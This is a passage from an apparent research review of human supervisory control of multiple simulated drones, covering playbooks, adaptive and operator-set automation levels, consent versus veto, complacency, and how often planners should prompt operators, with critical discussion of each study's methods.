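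| Smoke drifts across one side of a building that a drone is watching | Surveillance keeps the drone circling, so it sees only smoke for half of each circle | Draw a route that stays on the clear side |

These events test different abilities. When the helicopter arrives, the operator soon finds that nothing on the menu fits, so the main risk is slow or clumsy manual control. With the van, the operator may call Prosecute Target because it is quick and nearly right. With the smoke, the operator has to notice that a play is failing even though the drone appears to be doing exactly what it was told.

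Complacency matters most in the third case. When an experimenter announces an event by radio, the participant does not have to notice it and only has to choose and carry out a response. A fast response to the helicopter would therefore be poor evidence that the same operator would soon spot the smoke.

### A surprise that required manual control

*Evaluating the Benefits and Potential Costs of Automation Delegation for Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Shaw, Emfield and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that included such an event. Participants controlled three simulated aircraft at three levels of delegation, and the researchers varied how busy the participants were. One unannounced event did not suit the higher-level plays and required manual control.

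Under both the lower and the higher task load, participants did best when they had the highest-level plays and could also revert to manual control. They also responded fastest to the unannounced event in this condition, although the plays they had been using did not help with it.

Part of this result follows from the design. The event required manual control, so an operator who could use only plays would have had no good response. The design therefore built in the need to be free to revert to manual control, much as Furukawa's model of RoboFlag built in the assumption that choosing adds a burden. The more informative finding is that participants with the highest-level plays were faster than those who worked at lower levels and were presumably more used to manual control.

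Responding to a surprise involves noticing it, deciding what to do and working the controls. People who have been using manual control should have an advantage in the last step, because their hands are already on the right controls. If operators with plays were faster overall, they probably noticed the event sooner or decided more quickly. Plays may have given them more attention to spare. This explanation fits the 2009 comparison of plays, scripts and tools in the same simulator, in which operators with plays also did better on a secondary task.

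The plays may instead have left the aircraft in better positions. If Surveillance had already placed a drone near the event, the operator would have had less to do than one whose drones were scattered. Operators steering by hand may also have finished what they were doing before responding to the event. In either case, plays would still have been useful, but the fast response would be weak evidence of how closely operators were watching.

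The result for task load differs from RoboFlag, where flexible interfaces lost their advantage with eight robots. Participants in the study by Shaw and colleagues had three aircraft in both task-load conditions, so the harder condition did not require them to keep track of more vehicles. Flexible delegation may keep its advantage better when events come faster than when there are more vehicles. Alternatively, the harder condition may not have been hard enough to overload anyone.

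### The three experiments reported in 2011

Miller, Shaw and colleagues reported three experiments on some of the conditions in their taxonomy. In their abstract, they call the effect of badly fitting plays more interesting than the benefits of well-fitting ones, but they do not give the results there. Fern and colleagues later cited this paper, the 2010 study and the 2009 comparison together as showing that plays improved mission performance and operator workload, compared with manual control or with automation of one aircraft at a time.

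That favorable summary concerns the general benefits of plays. An interface could improve average performance over a whole mission and still make operators worse at handling the one event that no play fits. If an operator saves 30 seconds on each of ten routine jobs and loses two minutes on a surprise, plays still save three minutes overall, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens during the two-minute delay.

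The papers are also not independent of each other. Miller, Shaw and Parasuraman co-wrote both the 2010 and 2011 papers, and the 2010 study may well be one of the three experiments. Miller and Parasuraman had already argued for playbooks for years. They deserve some credit for seeking conditions where their own idea might fail, but a team with no stake in it has yet to repeat the test.

### What one surprise per person can show

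Researchers normally get a precise measure of reaction time by averaging many responses from each participant, but this does not work for surprises. Once participants have met one event that no play fits, they know there may be more and will watch for them, so only the first response measures how well prepared they were.

A single response is a noisy measure, because the participant may happen to be looking at the right part of the screen or typing a chat message. The researchers also have to compare different people, since each participant meets the first surprise with only one interface, even if they try them all. This loses the main advantage of a within-subjects design.

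Small groups are particularly poor at revealing rare but serious failures. Suppose that plays make one operator in ten so inattentive that they miss the event completely. The probability that nobody in a group of *n* participants misses it is:

probability of no misses = 0.9ⁿ

With 12 participants, the chance of seeing no sign of the problem is about 28 percent. With 30, it falls to about 4 percent. Even if all 12 participants respond, the true rate of misses could be as high as 22 percent by the usual 95 percent standard. The average reaction time won't reveal the problem either, because it leaves out anyone who never responds.

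Comparing operators who have plays with operators who do not has a further weakness. It combines the cost of being surprised with every other difference between the interfaces. To separate them, an experimenter could warn half of the participants that an event requiring manual control was coming. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Warned | Not warned | Cost of surprise |
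|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control only | 20 seconds | 22 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Plays and manual control | 12 seconds | 18 seconds | 6 seconds |

Here, operators with plays respond faster even without a warning, as they did in the study by Shaw and colleagues. Yet surprise delays them three times as much as it delays manual operators, as one would expect if plays had made them complacent. Operators can therefore respond quickly and still be somewhat complacent. The 2010 finding suggests that complacency did not outweigh the benefits of plays in that experiment, but it cannot rule out complacency.

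Later surprises can still help show whether participants find manual control difficult, because a slow response is less likely to come from inattention when they half expect trouble. If the same people were slow the first time and quick the second, surprise probably caused much of the original delay, although practice would also have helped. Varying the type of event would make later ones harder to anticipate, since a participant who has just dealt with a helicopter may not be looking for smoke.

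A laboratory participant may have seen plays work for only an hour or two, which leaves little time for complacency to develop. A professional operator could use the same play hundreds of times over several months before it first failed. That failure would be a much harder test, and laboratory studies of this length cannot reproduce it.

### Whether manual skill fades

These experiments are even less able to show whether operators forget how to work by hand. In the 2018 MUSIM experiment, participants practiced for an hour before the three conditions. They flew a guided 12-minute mission to learn how to move the aircraft and cameras, then four more of the same length to learn the tasks. They had to repeat any of these four in which they scored below 50 percent. If Shaw and colleagues trained their participants similarly, manual control was still fresh in the participants' minds when the unexpected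 event occurred.

Operators who always used plays would probably lose some manual skills faster than others. The Prosecute Target play prepares the laser and missile in the weapons menu, but the operator still presses the buttons that aim the laser and fire. Someone who always used the play would keep practicing with the buttons but might forget how to use the menu. They would also stay good at pointing a camera, because marking civilian vehicles requires it dozens of times per mission. An operator could therefore seem well practiced in manual control but be unable to complete an attack without the play.

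Practice also helps little if the operator doesn't realize that it is needed. Miller makes the person who delegates responsible for knowing the subordinate's limits and giving more explicit instructions when in doubt. With a playbook, this means knowing how each play works as well as what it is for. An operator who knows only that Route Recon is "the play for roads" might rely on it to watch one parked truck, not realizing that it sweeps the camera along the whole road.

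Participants in the 2018 experiment made some judgments of this kind. One recommended plays for setting up surveillance but preferred to couple two cameras when attacking. But overall, participants rated the camera tools and the plays equally useful, with an average score of 6.75 out of 7, although they had correctly attacked only about half as many high-value targets with the tools as with the plays. An operator who rated a play as generously might keep calling it for some time after it had stopped working.

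## Air Force and related simulations: who sets the level of automation

In the Army simulations, operators decided when to call a play and when to work by hand. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested several ways for software to make that decision instead. Operators did better when software adjusted the level of automation to their performance than when the level never changed. But adjusting it to performance was not significantly better than changing it on a timer. Operators who set the level themselves did slightly better on one task and were slightly slower on another.

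### The ALOA simulator

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes the laboratory's experiments from 2008 to 2013 with a simulator called ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy). An ALOA operator supervises several uncrewed aircraft that photograph targets. When new requests for photographs arrive, the operator assigns them to aircraft (the allocation task) and then reroutes those aircraft (the router task). The operator also interprets the photographs, answers chat messages and watches for changes on the display.

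Experimenters can set the level of automation separately for several of these tasks. The levels come from a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, which runs from no help at all to software that ignores the operator. Most of the experiments in this section used levels near the middle:

| Level | What the software does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an option, which the operator must then select | Nothing happens |
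| Consent | Prepares an option and carries it out if the operator approves | Nothing happens |
| Veto | Carries out an option unless the operator objects in time | The software acts |

Raising the level mostly changes the software's authority, whereas using plays mainly changes the delegation granularity.

### Checking an aid that is sometimes wrong

In the first ALOA experiment, participants supervised one or three aircraft and did the router task at three levels of automation. They took longest when automation was high, because they checked the aid's advice, which they knew could be wrong. An operator who receives a finished route has to work out why it bends around a missile site, which they would already know if they had drawn it themselves. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that designers should make the software's reasons easier to see.

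In a later experiment with a heavier workload, participants seem to have had the opposite problem. At the high level of automation, they missed an error the router made after a series of correct routes. When the router was often wrong, participants did better at the low level, where they made more of the selections themselves.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) offers a way to reconcile these results. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An ALOA operator who checks a route has less time for the photographs waiting in the queue. After ten good routes, checking the eleventh may not seem worth the delay. An operator with little else to do has time to check every route, which is slow but safe.

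On this account, complacency is a way of dividing attention that works well until the aid makes a mistake. Telling operators to be more careful may not help much, because being careful about one task means neglecting another. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The same account could explain why operators with plays responded quickly to a surprise in the Army simulations, if the plays had left them with spare attention.

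Two further ALOA experiments complicate this explanation. In one, Lin and colleagues (2018) overloaded the operators, who became less accurate, neglected more of their surveillance tasks and tended to use the automation less. If competing work always made people rely more on automation, they would have used it more. Perhaps they were too busy to look at its advice.

Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied the opposite condition, a long and undemanding mission. For two hours, 131 students supervised four aircraft, with only about two tasks a minute. The harder task was to tell enemy tanks from slightly different friendly ones and then approve or reject the software's strike recommendation. The software was right 60 percent of the time for some students and 86.7 percent for others.

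Wohleber and colleagues expected tired students to save effort by accepting more recommendations, but the students accepted fewer as the tank task went on, and their accuracy fell, especially with the less reliable software. Students with the more reliable software could have been right 86.7 percent of the time by accepting every recommendation. The decline in agreement does not look like complacency, but it may reflect boredom rather than growing distrust. The researchers measured dependence on the software by how often students agreed with it, and a student who has stopped paying attention and clicks at random between two options will agree only half the time.

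### Mixing high and low levels

Allocation and routing are linked, since an operator cannot route the aircraft until each has its new targets. Ruff, Calhoun and others set each task to either a low or a high level of automation, which gives four combinations. Participants completed both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. The cost of mixing levels is:

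cost of mixing = average time with one high and one low − average time with both high or both low

Each average includes each task once at the high level and once at the low level, so any general advantage of high automation cancels out. The result is an interaction, so a designer who finds the best level for allocation and the best level for routing in separate tests may still get a poor combination.

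Participants in this experiment reported fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated it with more frequent and harder tasks. Similar levels of automation across tasks again gave better performance, this time on several of them. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the worse performance with differing levels to mode errors, in which operators act on a false belief about what the software is doing. For example, an operator who has just watched the software assign the aircraft may wait for new routes to appear, forgetting that routing is still manual.

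Slower performance alone does not prove that operators were confused. They may have known which jobs were theirs but needed time to switch from approving a plan to making one, much as RoboFlag operators took longer to give an order of a different kind. Researchers could distinguish confusion from switching time by counting mistakes, such as pauses while operators waited for software that was not going to act, or by stopping the mission and asking operators what the software was handling.

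Under flexible delegation, an operator who can set the level of automation for each task will often mix levels. If the problem with mixing is confusion about which level each task is at, operators who choose the levels themselves should suffer less from it, because they are more likely to remember what they chose. If the problem is switching between two ways of working, choosing the levels will not remove it. Software that changes levels by itself could cause both problems. Ruff and Calhoun warn that raising the level to relieve a busy operator, or lowering it to prevent complacency, could do more harm than good if the operator loses track.

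### An aid that starts when the operator misses changes

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports some of the most favorable results for adaptive automation. Participants supervised one drone and one ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They had to identify each of the drone's targets within six seconds, help the ground vehicle when it stopped, answer radio calls and press a key whenever an icon moved on the map.

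In a first experiment, 16 people worked without automation and often missed changes. They noticed 35.2 percent of the icon movements that occurred while they were busy with the drone, and 13.3 percent of those that coincided with a flashing signal from the ground vehicle. Doubling the drone's targets from 10 to 20 reduced the share they noticed while they were busy with the drone from 42.2 to 28.1 percent.

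In the second experiment, another 16 people flew 12 missions each under three conditions. Under manual control, they had no help. With static automation, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. With adaptive automation, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the four icon movements so far. The main results were as follows, with workload rated for the whole mission and the other figures taken from its second half:

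| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer a radio call | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation improved awareness and reduced workload. Adaptive automation was significantly better than static automation on every measure in the table except the situation awareness questions. Participants noticed about 35 percent more icon movements with adaptive automation, although the paper gives the gain as 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another.

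The advantage of adaptive over static automation is hard to explain, because participants received nearly the same help in both conditions. The 16 participants each flew four missions with adaptive automation, and the software took over in 60 of the 64. In those 60, participants got the same aid at the same moment as with static automation. Even if they had noticed every icon movement in the other four missions, they must still have noticed about 55 percent in these 60, compared with 42.9 percent with static automation. Parasuraman and colleagues also got the same statistical results when they left out the participants who had not received the aid.

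Something other than well-timed help must therefore have caused most of the difference. Some missions may have been easier than others, or participants may have approached the conditions differently. Chance is less likely, at least for workload, where the difference was highly significant. The experiment is good evidence that taking over target identification leaves a busy operator more attention for the map, but much weaker evidence that the help should depend on how the operator is doing.

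Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest that adaptive automation evens out differences between people. In the first set of missions with easier radio calls, three participants noticed enough changes to go without the aid and 13 did not. The two groups then performed equally well in the second half. But four icon movements are too few to measure a person's ability reliably. Someone who notices 60 percent of changes on average will notice at most one of four about 18 percent of the time. Some participants probably ended up in each group by luck, so the groups' scores would have moved closer together even without the aid.

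### What should trigger a change of level

The ALOA researchers used a trigger that could raise or lower the level of automation repeatedly. Software timed the participant on five types of task and used the results to set the level for interpreting photographs. In the first of these experiments, participants did better on that task and others when the level changed than when it stayed fixed. They also preferred the changing level and felt it reduced their workload.

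However, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. The extra help at the higher level probably improved participants' performance, which made the software less likely to lower the level again. Participants could therefore get stuck at a level where complacency is more likely. When the researchers made it easier for the software to lower the level, participants spent more time at low levels but were still faster and more accurate with the photographs than participants were with a fixed level.

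These two experiments could not show whether it mattered that the changes came when participants needed them. Any change might have made a dull task more interesting or reminded people to pay attention. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 24 participants. The level of automation depended on performance for one group and changed after set periods for the other, about as often as in an earlier experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

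This weakens the case for performance-based automation, but it does not show that a timer is just as good. If each group had 12 members, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The level of automation also changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the extra interruptions may have offset a benefit from better timing. Ruff and colleagues recommended a "yoked" design, in which each participant in the timer group gets the same changes at the same times as a partner in the other group. The partners would then differ only in whether the changes matched their own performance.

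The software can also set the wrong level of automation if it measures the wrong thing. Crystal Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, describes a participant in an earlier ALOA experiment who rushed through the aircraft health checks because they were easier than the photographs. The software counted this as good performance and kept automation low, although the participant was neglecting other tasks. It measured only speed, so hasty wrong answers could also have counted as good performance.

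Miller, an Air Force officer, tried weighting tasks by importance. This did not significantly improve overall performance, but participants found that the level of automation matched their performance better, and the software's changes surprised them significantly less. Reducing surprise is useful if unexpected changes make operators lose track of what the software is doing.

A trigger based on performance also responds late, since operators must do badly for a while before the software can detect it. According to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, this delay can range from tens of seconds to many minutes. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, the delay lasted half the mission. Automation can instead be triggered by the amount of incoming work. The same paper describes an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues (1997) in which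 military air traffic controllers had software that suggested descent paths. Measurements of their pupils and heart rates indicated lower workload when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time. A trigger based on traffic can act before anyone makes a mistake, but it doesn't account for how tired the controller is.

### When the operator sets the level

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) used ALOA to compare two ways of setting the level of automation for interpreting photographs. Each participant tried both. In some trials, software set the level based on performance. In others, participants could change it at any time by clicking in a window on the screen.

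Participants were slightly better at a separate change detection task when they controlled the level of automation, but took slightly longer over the photographs. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating kept them alert and that deciding on a level took some time. Miller and Parasuraman had predicted both this benefit and this overhead in 2007, and both seem to have been small here.

The slower work on photographs may have another cause. Some participants chose a level at which they had to approve every answer, while others chose one at which they only had to respond if they disagreed. Approving every answer takes time, so if participants chose that level more often than the software would have, they would have been slower even if choosing a level took no time. Comparing only photographs handled at the same level in both kinds of trial would remove this difference.

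Participants also had an easy choice, because they could adjust the level of automation for only one of several tasks and didn't have to reconsider it once they had set it. A playbook operator has to choose which vehicles to use and which play to call, and choose again whenever the situation changes. The small delay in this experiment is therefore a poor guide to how long those decisions take.

The levels participants chose were closely related to their personalities. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the veto level, while less extraverted people preferred to give consent. This may be a weakness of flexible delegation, because an operator's extraversion has little to do with how much help a mission requires. But the finding needs to be replicated. In another ALOA experiment, with 12 people, researchers found many links between personality and performance, and the pattern varied from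 task to task. Some links will appear by chance when researchers test many of them in a small group.

### Consent, veto and recommended handover

The operator and the software can share the decision about the level of automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming* recommends starting with systems that ask permission before they take over a task, or that announce a takeover and let the operator cancel it. The paper would allow software to act without permission in emergencies that threaten the crew. The operator then decides only when the software proposes a change, which should reduce both the work of choosing and the risk of surprise.

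No ALOA experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe tested this arrangement for changing levels, but other researchers have studied consent and veto for single decisions. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people worked with four drones that photographed soldiers in a simulated desert. They had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose a safe route for a convoy. The software gave no help with labeling at the manual level, suggested a label at the advice level and filled one in for approval at the consent level. At the veto level, it filed the label at once, and participants could correct it afterwards.

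| Level | Targets correct | Workload (0 to 100) | Chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | None |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Consent and veto gave significantly better accuracy and lower workload than the other two levels. Advice hardly helped, apparently because participants still had to look at every picture and select the label themselves.

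The accuracy scores at the veto level make the participants' contribution look larger than it was. The drones missed two of 26 targets and mislabeled another two, so a participant who did nothing would have finished with 22 correct, or about 85 percent. If the score covers all 26 targets, the average at the veto level was 23, so participants corrected about one of the software's four mistakes. They corrected fewer wrong labels than at the advice or consent level, and found fewer of the targets the drones had missed than at any other level. Rebensky and colleagues see this as complacency and prefer consent, which reduced workload almost as much as veto did.

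The missed targets fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account less well than the uncorrected labels do. Veto removed most of the manual work, so participants should have had more attention for searching the video, yet they found fewer targets. Some may have stopped looking once the software seemed to be handling everything.

Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, tested recommended handover more directly, though with the pilot of a single aircraft. In their simulator, STAR-SKY, participants flew a Rafale fighter, attacked ground targets, refueled in the air and used information from a drone. In some sessions they had no assistance. In others they could switch on a simple autopilot when they wanted, or software recommended handing over control and they could accept or reject the recommendation.

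| Arrangement | Performance | Strikes missed | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Pilot switches on the autopilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| Software recommends handover | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

The differences all favor recommended handover, but this was a pilot study, and Paul and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. The averages would fit four people flying each arrangement twice. In that case, participants missed only one fewer strike out of 24 with recommendations than with the pilot-activated autopilot. The sessions also appear in a fixed order, which starts with no assistance, ends with recommendations, and then repeats. If participants flew them in that order, they had the most practice when they received recommendations.

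The software that recommended handover could also do more than the simple autopilot, such as flying the aircraft to its next objective. Participants may have done better because of that extra ability, regardless of who proposed the handover. STAR-SKY also has an automatic mode, in which software takes control according to preset criteria, but the published results do not include it. To find out who should decide, researchers would have to offer the same autopilot in every condition and change only who switches it on.

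## MIT simulations: setting goals for a planner at different tempos

The ALOA experiments mostly varied how far software could act without approval. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mary Cummings, Andrew Clare and colleagues studied the coarsest kind of delegation, in which the operator sets goals and a planning program decides which vehicle does what. Operators who could change the planner's goals during a mission were no busier than those who could not, and their missions went no better overall. Frequent prompts to review new plans increased workload and worsened results. In an older MIT experiment, operators managed the schedule themselves and scored lower when more unexpected events occurred.

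### What the operator leaves to the planner

In the OPS-USERS simulator, one operator supervises four vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search for hidden targets, track the ones they find and destroy hostile ones. The operator has to identify each target and approve every weapon launch. They can mark places to search, but cannot choose which vehicle goes there. Unlike MUSIM operators, who could always fly an aircraft by hand if a play failed, OPS-USERS operators can only give the planner different tasks or goals.

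The planner works like an auction. Each vehicle's computer picks the tasks that would add most to the score of its own plan, and bids the amount each would add. The vehicles exchange bids, each task goes to the highest bidder, and the process repeats until no two vehicles claim the same task. Suppose tracking a ship would add 6 points to the helicopter's plan but 9 to the uncrewed boat's, because the boat is already near the ship. The boat gets the task, and the operator does not have to compare the vehicles' positions.

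*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) reports that this program could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second. It also reports that human guidance improved performance by up to 50 percent, but did not significantly improve tasks that required fast, exact calculation. In searches, the software looked only four waypoints ahead because the amount of calculation grows quickly with the length of the path. An operator can help by noticing that a distant corner of the map is still unsearched and sending the vehicles there.

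### How the weights determine the plan

The planner compares plans by means of an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score. In its simplest form, this is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ

Each *q* measures how well the plan does on one quantity, such as the area it covers, and the weight *w* determines how much that quantity counts. Designers usually fix the weights in advance. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change them during the mission. Operators could prioritize area coverage, search tasks they had created, target tracking, destruction of hostile targets or fuel efficiency.

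Each quantity the operator selected had a weight of 1, and the others had a weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the planner would not schedule attacks without the operator's permission.

Suppose the planner is comparing three plans, and only area coverage and target tracking matter (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Area coverage | Target tracking | Score if only area is selected | Score if only tracking is selected | Score if both are selected |
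|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles search | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.245 | 1.1 |
| All vehicles track | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.815 | 1.1 |
| Vehicles divide the work | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.635 | 0.73 | 1.3 |

If the operator selects only area coverage, the first plan has the highest score, 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.91. The second plan scores highest if the operator selects only tracking, and the third does so only if the operator selects both. An operator allowed to select only one quantity at a time therefore cannot get the vehicles to divide the work and has to alternate between searching and tracking.

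### Choosing one objective or several

Clare, Cummings and colleagues divided 30 students and researchers into three groups of ten. One group used a planner with a fixed objective function, another could select one objective at a time, and the third could select any combination. Each participant flew two 20-minute missions. In the standard mission, the instructions never changed. In the dynamic mission, new instructions arrived every five minutes:

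| Minutes | First priority | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Search as much area as possible | Tracking is a low priority; destroy nothing |
| 5–10 | Search the southeast and southwest | Then track known targets; destroy nothing |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely | Then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets | None |

Neither way of choosing objectives suited all of these instructions. From minute 10, participants who could combine objectives were able to select tracking, fuel and destruction together but not rank them. Those limited to one objective had to leave out the other two or keep switching.

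Over the whole mission, the groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, time spent tracking targets or hostile targets destroyed. But participants limited to one objective found more targets than the others in the first five minutes of the dynamic mission, when searching was the main priority. Limiting operators to one objective therefore seems to work well when a mission has a single purpose.

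However, these participants changed the objective function an average of 28.3 times per mission, or about once every 42 seconds. Those who could combine objectives changed it 12.4 times, or about once every 97 seconds. The average time spent in the planning display did not differ significantly between the three groups, which suggests that deciding on the changes took little extra time, although operators can also think about objectives while looking at the map.

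Three participants destroyed a hostile target while the instructions forbade it, and all three were in the single-objective group. Clare and colleagues suggest that making so many changes gave this group more opportunities for error. This is plausible but uncertain. If three of the 30 participants had made this mistake for reasons unrelated to the interface, all three would have been in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

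### Better awareness, and more confidence than results

Participants who could combine objectives answered questions about the mission more accurately than those who could choose only one. Their advantage over the group with no choice narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), although the paper's discussion calls it significant. Participants also received messages revealing whether unidentified targets were friendly or hostile, and both groups with a choice were better at updating the targets' labels than the group with no choice.

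Clare and colleagues attribute the improved awareness to operators' greater involvement in managing goals. This resembles the argument for playbooks, that people who make plans pay closer attention to them. But the single-objective group changed goals most often and did no better on the questions than the group that could not change them at all. Perhaps repeated switching took up the attention that operators would otherwise have gained from being involved. The statistical tests on awareness also treated each participant's two missions as if different people had flown them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

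Workload differed little between the groups, which were busy for similar shares of the mission and gave similar ratings of how busy they felt. In the dynamic mission, participants who could combine objectives replied to two chat questions significantly faster than the fixed group, and the single-objective group was also faster than the fixed group on one of them. Response times did not differ significantly in the standard mission, so the evidence that choosing goals left people with spare attention is only modest.

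Participants who could combine objectives rated their performance and confidence highest, even though their missions had not gone significantly better. One of them still complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Feeling in control may encourage operators to use a planner, but it can also make them slow to suspect a mistake.

An earlier experiment found a similar gap between preference and measured results. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) describes how Forest and colleagues had six people plan drone missions in advance, with up to 15 minutes for each plan. Participants rated the interface with the most control over the weights highest, but produced the best plans when they could not change the weights at all. The experimenters scored plans on high target value and short mission time, while participants said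 afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as risk. A plan that scored badly may therefore have been the one the participant wanted.

Participants were significantly busier in the dynamic mission than in the standard one but found 11 percent more targets, so new instructions every five minutes do not seem to have overloaded them. However, the extra targets could be explained by the different instructions, because the dynamic mission began with an order to search, while participants in the standard mission were told to track and destroy whatever they found. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that the new messages may also have helped by reminding people of their goals.

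### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

A planner that can produce a new plan every second could interrupt the operator almost continuously. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) used the same simulator to study how often the planner should prompt operators to review a new plan. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, the software prompted operators with a sound and a green button if it had found a plan it scored as better than the current one. Operators could accept, reject or try to modify the plan, or ask for a new one at any time.

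More frequent prompts increased workload, measured as the share of the mission in which operators were busy, and worsened performance. The basic arithmetic is simple:

share of time spent reviewing = time per review / time between reviews

If each review took 10 seconds (an invented figure), an operator who followed every prompt would spend 8 percent of the mission on reviews at the slowest rate and 33 percent at the fastest. This would leave less time for identifying targets and deciding where to search. Each prompt also interrupts other work, which takes up more time.

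This experiment provides some of the most direct evidence on tempo in the research on uncrewed vehicles, because the experimenters controlled the rate. But the extra demands came from the planner, and its designers could have slowed them down, whereas an operator in the field cannot control how often enemy vehicles appear. The experiment also used goal-level delegation throughout, so it cannot show whether a fast tempo would have reduced performance more with plays or waypoints. In the Army simulations, plays with manual control kept their advantage when participants were busier.

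### Who followed the prompts

Operators who generally followed the prompts ("Consenters") performed better and had lower workload than those who did not. Although more prompts meant more work, some operators who ignored them kept asking for new plans at times they chose themselves. This made them busier and, according to Cummings, Clare and Hart, kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Frequent replanning could have this effect by reassigning vehicles before they finished their tasks.

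People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and perform better, while poor performance was associated with negative attitudes toward drones. These are correlations, and participants chose whether to follow the prompts, so the Consenters may have done well because they were more skilled or more motivated. Telling a randomly chosen half of the participants to follow the prompts would have tested whether doing so helps.

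Some operators had reasons to resist the prompts. About 35 percent of participants found the planner frustrating, and Clare quotes one who complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Such complaints led Clare to develop the adjustable objective function. If the planner's weights are wrong for the situation, a higher-scoring plan may be worse, and an operator who accepts every prompt will be following the wrong goals.

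Clare (2013) later found, in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, that frequent gamers tended to trust the planner too much. Gamers performed 10 percent better when primed to trust it less than when primed to trust it more. The gamers' willingness to cooperate may therefore have given them an advantage over people who rejected the planner, but a disadvantage against people who checked its suggestions more critically.

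### When operators set the rate themselves

One remedy for badly timed prompts is to let operators choose how often they come. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial with which they could set the interval anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each person flew three 15-minute missions, one starting at each of the three earlier intervals. They changed the setting in 62 percent of the missions:

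| Starting interval | 30 s | 45 s | 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed it | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Average interval over the mission | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Median interval over the mission | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |

The averages and medians exclude the ten missions in which someone turned the prompts off. The medians show that the starting value strongly influenced people. When it was 30 or 45 seconds, at least half stayed at or very near it on average, while a minority chose much longer intervals. Designers therefore still need to choose a sensible default, even when operators can change the setting.

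The starting interval did not significantly affect how busy operators were or how they rated their workload. Clare, Maere and Cummings conclude that the dial helped people control their workload, since the fixed intervals in the earlier experiment had produced clear differences. This conclusion is encouraging, but it rests on a comparison between two experiments, and all the participants in the second had already practiced with the simulator. A direct test would give some people the dial and others fixed prompts.

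Even with the dial, starting at 30 seconds harmed performance. Participants found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in those missions, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds. The reason is unclear, because on average participants reviewed plans about equally often and were about equally busy whatever the starting interval. The average prompting interval was also not significantly correlated with any measure of performance.

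Perhaps frequent sounds and flashes distract people even when they don't respond to them. Clare, Maere and Cummings used three scenarios of similar difficulty but do not say whether they always paired each starting interval with the same one. If they did, a slightly harder scenario could also explain the poor results at 30 seconds.

The best replanning rate also depends on the mission's goals. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), an earlier account of the work with the dial, reports that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. A commander who mainly wants surveillance might therefore prefer to replan less often than one who wants attacks.

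### Scheduling four aircraft by hand

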